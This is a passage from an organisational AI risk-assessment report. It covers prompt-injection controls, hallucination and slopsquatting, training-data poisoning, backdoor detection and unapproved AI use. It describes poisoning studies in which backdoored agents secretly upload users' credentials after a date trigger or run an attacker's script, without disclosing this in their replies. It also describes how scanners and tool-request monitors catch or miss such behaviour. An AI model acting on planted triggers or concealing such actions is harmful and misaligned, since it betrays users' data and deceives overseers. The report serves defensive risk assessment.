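A read-only summariser receives one document, has no tools and no access to other data, and shows its answer as plain text. An attacker can make the summary false or incomplete, but cannot use it to steal anything. Marking and the model's own resistance are enough here if staff open the original before they act on anything important. However, the product must really be read-only. Copilot was answering questions when EchoLeak gave it a way to send data out through an automatically loaded image, and MATRA's data-leak case included the same route. The association should switch off images and active links in the answers, which costs almost nothing.

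An email agent has all three parts of Willison's combination, so it needs controls that still work after the model has followed an attacker's instruction.

| Control | Read-only summariser | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and trained resistance | Sufficient with plain-text output | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Filter on incoming text | Optional | Worth having, especially if the product includes it |
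| No automatic images or links | Necessary | Necessary |
| Restricted recipients | Not applicable | Necessary |
| Reduced privileges while reading outside text | Already the case | Necessary |
| Planning separate from untrusted text | Not needed | Needed if one task combines outside emails with private files |
| Log of tool requests, with alerts for refused ones | Not applicable | Necessary, because failed attempts can reveal an attack early |

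A small organisation can get much of this protection without building CaMeL itself. The housing association could split its assistant in two. One part reads incoming emails and can only create repair tickets. The other looks up tenant files for the clerk, sends email only to addresses already on file, and never receives the text of an outside email. A clerk who wants to use something from an email types it in. This takes a little longer, but the stranger's white text can no longer reach the part of the assistant that opens tenant files.

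The split fails if staff want an agent to handle whatever an email asks for, because the outside text then determines the action. The association can let the agent handle harmless requests, such as a change of appointment, by limiting it to a fixed list of actions. Requests that involve a tenant's file or a payment should go to a clerk.

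## When does a model's false output become a security risk?

Hallucination causes harm when a person relies on the false answer, a program acts on it, or an attacker has predicted it and prepared for it. An assessor needs an error rate to score this risk, but published rates for recent models range from about 1% to 94%, depending on the test.

### Why models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. The first is the initial training on huge amounts of text. Models learn to spell well at this stage because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

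Their theory uses an idea of Alan Turing's to set a lower limit on such errors. A birdwatcher who has seen many species exactly once has probably missed many others. Similarly, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, and it doesn't apply to a model that always replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable.

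In the second stage, developers train the model to give useful answers and test it. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know", so training for high scores favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

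They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same guess loses 6 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 9). Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. They argue from incentives and don't show experimentally that changing the scoring makes a model more honest, but their argument fits the low rates of wrong answers that some models now achieve by abstaining.

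The first stage matters more for an organisation. For example, the special terms that an insurance broker negotiated for one client are probably not in any training text, so the model can only guess at them unless the software puts the contract into the prompt.

### Compared with software bugs and human error

An ordinary software bug, such as one that miscalculates premiums for people born on 29 February, happens every time the same conditions occur, so a programmer can correct the faulty line and test that the error has gone. A hallucination may or may not come back when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had made models invent the name of a software package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the invented name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never did.

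When a model gives a false answer, there is also no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier can retrain the model, but that may change other answers. The customer can add a correct document to the retrieval store, which helps only with questions the document covers.

Human error is a closer comparison, since clerks also misremember and sometimes bluff. But a clerk writes perhaps a few dozen answers a day, and will often admit to being unsure or ask a colleague. A model can write thousands, often without any sign that an answer may be wrong. A model that misreads a clause may also repeat the error to every customer who asks about it, while ten clerks are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

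### Three routes to harm

A person may rely on the false output. For example, one of the broker's employees might ask an assistant whether a client's policy covers flooding and pass its false "yes" on to the client, who discovers the error after a flood.

A program may also act on the output without a person checking it, as when the agent in MATRA's example cancelled paid bookings. Simple checks stop some errors in such output. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could assign codes from SNOMED, a standard list of medical concepts. When the models did not search the list, 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes they gave did not exist. A hospital database can reject nonexistent codes, but a real code for the wrong disease will pass the same check and enter the patient's record.

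Finally, an attacker may exploit a falsehood that a model repeats. The best-studied case concerns packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The attack, known as slopsquatting, has four steps:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and collects the package names in the answers that do not exist.
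2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of these names.
3. A programmer somewhere else asks a similar question, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of the problem. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, which produced 576,000 code samples. They collected package names from installation commands and by asking each model which packages its code needed, then checked the names against the package registries. Of the packages named, 5.2% of those from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

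In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best model in the 2024 study had achieved 3.6%, so the leading commercial models had hardly improved, while the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 had caught up with them. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low.

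All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package using one of them could reach customers of several suppliers. In November 2026, Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) in about six months. One had carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of 104 names had been public by mistake for most of that time. This apparently did not attract registrations, but the study could only have detected a rise of roughly tenfold or more.

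These figures allow a rough estimate for a company whose programmers follow 5,000 package suggestions a year without checking them. If 4% of the names (200) are invented, and 1 in 2,282 invented names leads to malware, the company should expect 0.09 infections a year. If the 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, it should expect two a year. The first estimate corresponds to likelihood 2 on the five-step scale and the second to likelihood 4. Both may be too low, because an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often.

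Programmers do install such packages. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), a researcher published a harmless, empty package under a name that models often invent, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads probably came from automated copying. The name's appearance in a large technology company's public installation instructions is better evidence, because somebody must have added it without checking what it was.

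### Error rates of recent models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, but this is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, that rate is about 57% (12 out of 21).

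Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64, so it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. It therefore gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2, but also far fewer wrong ones. A broker who can pass unanswered questions to an expert should prefer that trade-off, while someone collecting ideas for a speech may not.

Answering from a supplied document is a different skill from recalling facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. GLM 4.5 fabricated answers at a rate of 1.19%, while some much larger models exceeded 25%, and rates rose steeply with document length. Model rankings can also reverse between the two skills. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro at staying faithful to a document (74.2% against 69.0%) but lost on recall (63.2% against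 76.4%).

Long conversations are harder still. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 of them, covering law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models to use software that does not exist. The models went along with 94% of the prompts about invented npm packages.

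| Test | What the model has to do | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Recall facts | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* | Answer from a supplied document | Fabricated answers | 1.19% for GLM 4.5, over 25% for some others |
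| *HalluHard* | Hold a long specialist conversation | Cases with a hallucination | Over 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
| Churilov | Write code for ordinary questions | Invented names among package mentions | 3.6% to 5.0% for five models |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | Notice that an npm package does not exist | Prompts on which the model fabricates | 94% across 17 models |

These numbers depend on the questions asked and the unit of measurement, so none of them can go into a risk register as "the hallucination rate". The last two rows concern the same kind of error but differ by a factor of about 20 because the questions in the last row contain a trap. The unit can change the ranking even within one test. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%), because it declined almost a third of the prompts.

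For the estimate to apply to its own system, the broker has to measure the error rate on its own questions, with its own documents and model. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds three wrong, the estimated rate is 1%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

### What false output has cost

Court decisions provide the best public record of people relying on false output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The database listed about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor's blog.

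The total tripled in less than ten months. More people may be using AI for court filings, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the increase does not mean that models became less reliable. An error rate cannot be calculated from the database because nobody counts the filings without invented citations.

Well under half of the US cases involve a lawyer, and most of the others probably concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In a sample of 114 US cases, Stanford CIS found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms, where there may be no colleague to read a filing before it goes out.

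Court-ordered payments over false AI citations have been moderate so far. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in a 2026 case, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order to pay more than $55,000 and a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Payments of this size have impact 2 on the five-step scale, but that rating doesn't include lost clients or lost cases. The New York judge had already ended the case as a punishment.

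Consultancies face the same risk. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

### From an error rate to a yearly loss

The expected loss is the product of four numbers:

Yearly loss = uses per year × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per uncaught error

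Suppose the broker's assistant drafts 20,000 answers to customers a year, 200 of them (1%) are wrong, and staff miss 10% of the wrong ones. Then 20 false answers reach customers each year. If each costs €500 on average, mostly in small compensation payments, the annual loss is €10,000.

Rare, expensive errors can change this result. Suppose one uncaught error in 1,000 concerns the cover for a whole factory and costs the broker €1 million. With 20 uncaught errors a year, this happens once in 50 years on average, but it adds €20,000 to the expected yearly loss (0.02 × €1 million), twice as much as all the everyday errors together.

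The broker will probably not see this in its own records. After five years and 100 uncaught errors, there is still a 90% chance that none has been expensive (0.999¹⁰⁰), in which case the average recorded loss would still be around €500. Multiplying likelihood and impact ranks would not help either, because the everyday errors score 5 (5 × 1) and the factory error scores 4 (1 × 4). The broker should give the two kinds of error separate lines in the register, each with its own frequency and loss.

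The formula also does not account for how errors cluster. The 200 wrong drafts could contain 200 different mistakes, or the same clause misread 200 times. The expected loss may be the same, but in the second case an employee who believes the false answer once will probably believe it every time.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The loss depends as much on the share of errors that staff miss as on the model's error rate. If staff miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, the loss doubles. A more accurate model may make staff less careful, because someone who finds one error in 1,000 drafts has little reason to keep reading closely. If the error rate halves but the share of missed errors doubles, the broker's loss stays the same.

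The court cases show that professionals miss errors they have a duty to find, and that a company policy does not always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. After learning that quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. The cited cases were real, so a search for their names would not have revealed the problem. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

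Programmers can also trust AI too much. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance led programmers to write less secure code and gave them a false sense of security.

This evidence shows that over-reliance happens, but not how often reviewers miss errors, because a database of failures leaves out the errors they caught. The broker can measure its own miss rate by secretly adding 50 false answers to the drafts and intercepting any that staff approve. If staff miss ten, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. The test costs little and may also keep staff more alert.

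### Controls that fit the use

| Use | What an error usually costs | Proportionate control |
|---|---|---|
| Internal drafts and ideas | Some working time | A notice that the text may contain errors |
| Advice to customers | Compensation and complaints | Answers based on supplied sources, with regular checks of a sample |
| Payments, medical records, court filings, software installation | A large or irreversible loss | An automatic check against a trusted list, or review by an expert |

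A notice is enough as long as the text stays a draft. If an employee sends it to a customer, the next row applies.

For customer advice, the software should retrieve the relevant passage and show it beside the answer, so that an employee can compare the two. How much retrieval helps depends on the task. In the SNOMED test it almost eliminated nonexistent codes. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that it cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. Another defence in that study, which changes how the model selects its next token, raised the rate to 32.3%, so a buyer should ask for test results before paying for such a feature.

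Retrieval alone does not make an answer reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. By checking a sample of answers each month, the broker can notice if its own tool's hallucination rate rises, for example after the supplier changes the model.

For irreversible decisions, an automatic check is best where a trusted list exists, because it gives the same result every time, while people get tired. *PackMonitor* (2026) runs such a check while the model is still producing its answer, with the aim of eliminating invented package names. However, Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. A company should therefore compare names with its own list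 of approved packages. Similarly, the town council needs its phone calls because a valid account number may belong to a different supplier.

Whether a policy covers a flood can't be settled with a list, so an expert has to check it. Having a second person spend three minutes on each of the broker's 20,000 answers would take 1,000 hours and cost €40,000 at €40 an hour, which is more than the expected loss of €30,000. But suppose the expensive errors can occur only in the 500 answers about large commercial policies. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of those, at €60 an hour, costs €5,000 a year. If the expert catches 80% of the expensive errors, the review reduces the expected loss by €16,000.

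## How can training data be poisoned, and which organisations are exposed?

A model may also give a false answer because somebody has poisoned its training data. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whatever the model's size. A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and make the backdoor survive later training. Most organisations never train a model. Outsiders can most easily poison their AI through a retrieval store or an agent's memory, where one false document may be enough.

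### What planted examples do to a model

The training program treats a planted document like any other and adjusts the model's weights to make its wording more probable. The effect depends on what the planted documents have in common. Large amounts of random or contradictory text make the model worse at everything. This is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because test scores fall and users complain.

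An attacker can plant a specific falsehood in a model by adding many documents that repeat it to the training data. Alber and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation made up 0.001% of their training data, yet harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A filter that used a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its alarms was false.

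A backdoor might make an insurer's model approve every claim that contains a certain odd phrase. Other training documents rarely contain the phrase, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

### Why poisoning is harder to find than malicious code

Among conventional security threats, data poisoning most resembles malicious code in a software library that many companies use. A programmer can remove that code by comparing the new version of the library with the old one and deleting the added lines. Behaviour planted in a model can't be removed this way, because it is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read like source code.

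Ordinary tests may not detect poisoning either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behaved normally until the computer's date reached 2026, so a company that tested one in 2025 would have found nothing wrong. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, the agents did the task and also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's.

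Removing a backdoor is also harder than deleting code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. An owner who doesn't know the trigger still cannot confirm that the backdoor has gone, so retraining on clean data may be the only dependable repair.

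A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, but they don't detect behaviour that the model learned in training.

### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

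Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

With 250 documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while their other output stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number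 of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The main experiment has four important limits:

- Gibberish is a nuisance, and a more harmful behaviour may need more documents.
- The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.
- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models probably have.
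- The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves.

Anthropic considers getting poisoned pages into the training data the attacker's main obstacle. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could just make that page longer. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a real attack would be.

### Getting into the data and surviving later training

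Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how an outsider could poison a public training dataset. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses without the content. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset.

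Public comment sections offer a broader route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training set by multiplying three shares:

1. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl have comments.
2. The software that extracts text from these pages keeps 71.9% of the comments.
3. About 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the filters for language and quality.

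The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who tries pages at random would need about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. An attacker who tries only pages with comments would need about 6,300 (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). However, the two results together don't demonstrate a complete attack. Some of those pages require a login, and the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites. Their comments averaged only 38 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens.

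Graf and colleagues also measured the effect of such comments, using texts that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The raw models clearly adopted the preference, but it mostly faded in the larger ones after the researchers trained them to follow instructions.

A backdoor can persist through later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the initial training data and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. Their trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of the targeted company might type in an ordinary request. It made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 32 attempts per request, the backdoor worked at least once on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

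| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Worked at all four sizes; later training not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preference for a brand | 0.1% of tokens | Up 19.0 percentage points at first, 2.6 after instruction training |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Running the attacker's script after an ordinary file path | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% of requests within 32 attempts |
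| Hu and colleagues, largest model | The same after a rare string of symbols | 0.0005% of tokens (2,500 documents) | 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts, in a single training run |

The third result needed far more than 250 documents. If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the data, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues found, an attacker would have to comment on more than 12 million pages. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

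Their documents would also be hard to filter out. Texts that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, worked much better than imitation conversations (92.7% against 3.2%). Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting the false rule. That could explain why the backdoor lasted while the brand preference faded. However, the two teams measured success differently, and 32 attempts per request give the attacker a better chance of succeeding.

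### Few confirmed cases

There are still few confirmed cases of poisoning in deployed AI systems. An early case was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016 users fed it racist messages until it posted its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. This was open vandalism and involved no hidden backdoor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists three "production incidents", including a poisoned agent memory, but gives no victim, date or loss for any of them.

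The low number is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and even then the victim may notice only a stolen password. The experiments don't provide a yearly frequency either, because the researchers poisoned their own models. An assessor therefore has to estimate likelihood mainly from who can add text to the data and what they would gain.

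### How well does backdoor detection work?

Microsoft's scanner is one of the most practical detectors, because it needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model often reproduces parts of its poisoning examples.
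2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each string in front of harmless questions and measures how strongly the model's attention and answers change.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten most suspicious strings changes the answers enough.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two detectors from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than their developers had reported. On the Llama 3.1 models, BAIT found 77% of the backdoors and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. However, Microsoft ran this comparison itself.

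With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%. Even a low rate would be a problem for anyone who scans many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. A scan of 1,000 models would produce about 20 false alarms and would probably find the one real backdoor.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoning examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of this in its own backdoored model. The paper's alternative method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference.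 On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. An expert can use the ranking to choose which prompts to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A normal model already has many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's results show that this argument is too pessimistic for simple backdoors with a fixed trigger. It is stronger when the attacker knows how the scanner works, and Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

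Another approach is to ignore the trigger and check what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each tool request before the software carries it out. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate requests, or about 17 a day for an agent that makes 1,000. But every malicious request in the test was the same upload, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

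### Four kinds of exposure

How much poisoning matters to an organisation depends on how it uses AI. The ratings below are rough judgements for typical cases, because there are no incident rates to support exact figures.

| Exposure | Likelihood | Impact | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a vendor's model | Low, unless the organisation is a valuable target | Depends on what the model may do | Poor, because the buyer sees only its behaviour | Days if another model is ready, otherwise up to the vendor |
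| Downloading open weights | Low from the original developer, higher from an unknown publisher | Up to control of the computer and its passwords | Moderate, because the organisation can scan and test the files | Days to replace the model and any exposed passwords |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on how many examples come from outsiders | Wrong answers or actions wherever the model is in use | Best before training, while people can read the examples | Days, if a clean base model and dataset exist |
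| Running a retrieval store or agent memory | Highest if outsiders can write to it | False answers, or harmful actions if an agent relies on them | Good, because the text is readable | Hours to restore the store, longer to correct past answers |

**Using a vendor's model.** A buyer normally cannot inspect the training data, but it can ask how the vendor filters text that anyone can post, how it tests each version for backdoors, and whether customers can return to an earlier version. The answers prove little by themselves. If the vendor cannot give any, though, the buyer has a reason to look for another vendor.

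An acceptance test checks the model on the buyer's own work. An insurance broker could run 300 questions with known answers before adopting a new version, then repeat some with different dates and client names. OWASP advises recording the model version, settings and test data with each result. Such a test can reveal a general drop in quality and some targeted falsehoods, but it will probably miss a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%. For an agent, limiting its actions is more useful than testing it. An agent that can contact only approved servers cannot download the attacker's script, whatever triggers the backdoor.

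An organisation that downloads open weights can check them with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so if the code matches the publisher's, nobody has altered the file since the publisher calculated it. This check takes minutes and is worth doing every time, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in *SilentCall*. The organisation should therefore also check the model's provenance, meaning who trained it, from which base model and with what data. The original developer's release is usually a safer choice than an anonymous adaptation.

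A model file saved in Python's pickle format can also run code when somebody opens it, while the safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them. Using safetensors removes the common route for malware but does not make a poisoned model safe.

Before giving an agent real access, the organisation can run it on an isolated computer with fake passwords and the date set forward. It can also make the agent's choice of tokens more random. With this change, one of the *SilentCall* models uploaded credentials on about 1.3% of requests even without the trigger, so 300 harmless requests would have a 98% chance of revealing the behaviour. A version with additional training uploaded them about half as often, which lowers the chance to roughly 86%.

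**Fine-tuning on in-house or scraped data.** Pallakonda and colleagues used 161 training runs to find out how many poisoned examples their backdoor needed. It never worked with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data, and it often worked with about 1,000 or more. The threshold probably differs for other behaviours and models, so 750 is not a safe limit. An outsider could hardly plant that many examples among 3,000 replies written by the broker's own staff, but could do so much more easily if the broker added 50,000 posts from a public forum.

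The most useful control is a record of where each example came from and when it arrived, with a limit on how many come from any one source. The broker can then look for outliers, such as near-identical texts, a sudden batch from new accounts or an unusual phrase that always gets the same reply. For scraped pages, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies from different dates and treating newly added comments as suspicious. These checks need few resources, but they can miss poisoned documents written in ordinary prose.

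After training, the broker should run test prompts that it kept out of the training data. It should try each prompt with and without possible triggers, including future dates, client names and unusual strings from the examples. If the answer changes for no good reason, somebody should investigate before the model goes into use. The broker should also keep the original model and every version of the dataset, so it can remove the bad examples and retrain.

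**Running a retrieval store or agent memory.** Suppose the housing association keeps its repair policies in the same folder as letters from tenants. A tenant uploads a letter stating that the association pays for all broken appliances. When someone else asks about a washing machine, the assistant copies the letter into the prompt. If the letter contains hidden instructions, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection.

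An agent's memory can be just as open to poisoning. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant false records in agents' memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That is the success rate for planting records, not for causing harmful actions, but a planted record may influence an unrelated conversation weeks later.

Write permissions are the main control. The association could keep its policies in a separate store that only two employees can change, and make each tenant's letters available only for that tenant's case. An agent should not save a stranger's statement as a fact to use with other people. For most organisations, these restrictions cost less than a backdoor scanner and protect the part of the system that outsiders can reach most easily.

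The association also needs earlier versions of the store and a log of the documents behind each answer. If the assistant gives 50 answers a day and the false letter stays in the store for 30 days, the assistant will give 1,500 answers in that time. If 2% of them use the letter, 30 need correcting, and an employee can use the log to find those 30 without checking all 1,500.

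## What does unapproved AI use put at risk, and does banning it help?

An organisation can only protect the AI it knows about. In surveys, anywhere from a fifth to more than half of employees use unapproved AI tools, so most companies almost certainly have some shadow AI. The risk depends on which data employees enter. Blocking keeps some tools off a company's network, but there is little evidence on how employees respond. For ordinary office work, buying an approved alternative is usually a better first step than blocking.

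### What counts as shadow AI

Shadow AI can involve contractors as well as employees, as NCSC-IE points out. At an insurance broker, it could include:

- A personal chatbot account. A claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a free account to get a summary.
- An AI feature inside approved software. The broker approved a video-call program years ago. After an update, the program offers to transcribe calls, and somebody clicks "yes" without knowing where the transcripts go.
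- A browser extension. An employee installs a writing aid that can read every page open in the browser, including the customer database.
- An agent on a work machine. In early 2026, when the personal agent OpenClaw became popular, a programmer installs it on a work laptop and connects it to the company mailbox.

Companies have long had similar trouble with shadow IT, such as private cloud storage, but it usually left a trace because somebody had to buy a licence, install a program or copy a file. A chatbot can be free and run in a browser tab, and employees type or paste the data into it. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for confidential data leaving the company, is poorly suited to catching this. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) explains that traditional DLP compares data with stored samples, fixed patterns and word lists. It can therefore miss a contract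 that an employee discusses with a chatbot one paragraph at a time.

Private storage also returns a file unchanged, whereas a chatbot generates new text that may be wrong, and an agent may act on that text.

### What can go wrong with one pasted letter

If the customer's letter mentions a diagnosis, the claims handler discloses it to the AI provider as soon as they press Enter, whether or not anyone reads it. Google warns users of its consumer Gemini app that human reviewers may see some chats, and advises them not to enter confidential information.

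What happens to the letter afterwards depends on the type of account. OpenAI may train models on chats from free and personal paid ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off, but by default it does not train on data from business accounts. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked consumer users to choose whether it may train on their chats. It can keep the data for up to five years if they agree, and otherwise removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Its commercial terms exclude training on customers' data by default.

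| | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the data | Often allowed, depending on the user's settings | Normally excluded by default |
| Retention | The provider's consumer terms and the user's settings | The contract and the administrator's settings |
| Who can search or delete the chats | The employee | The employer, within the limits of the product |
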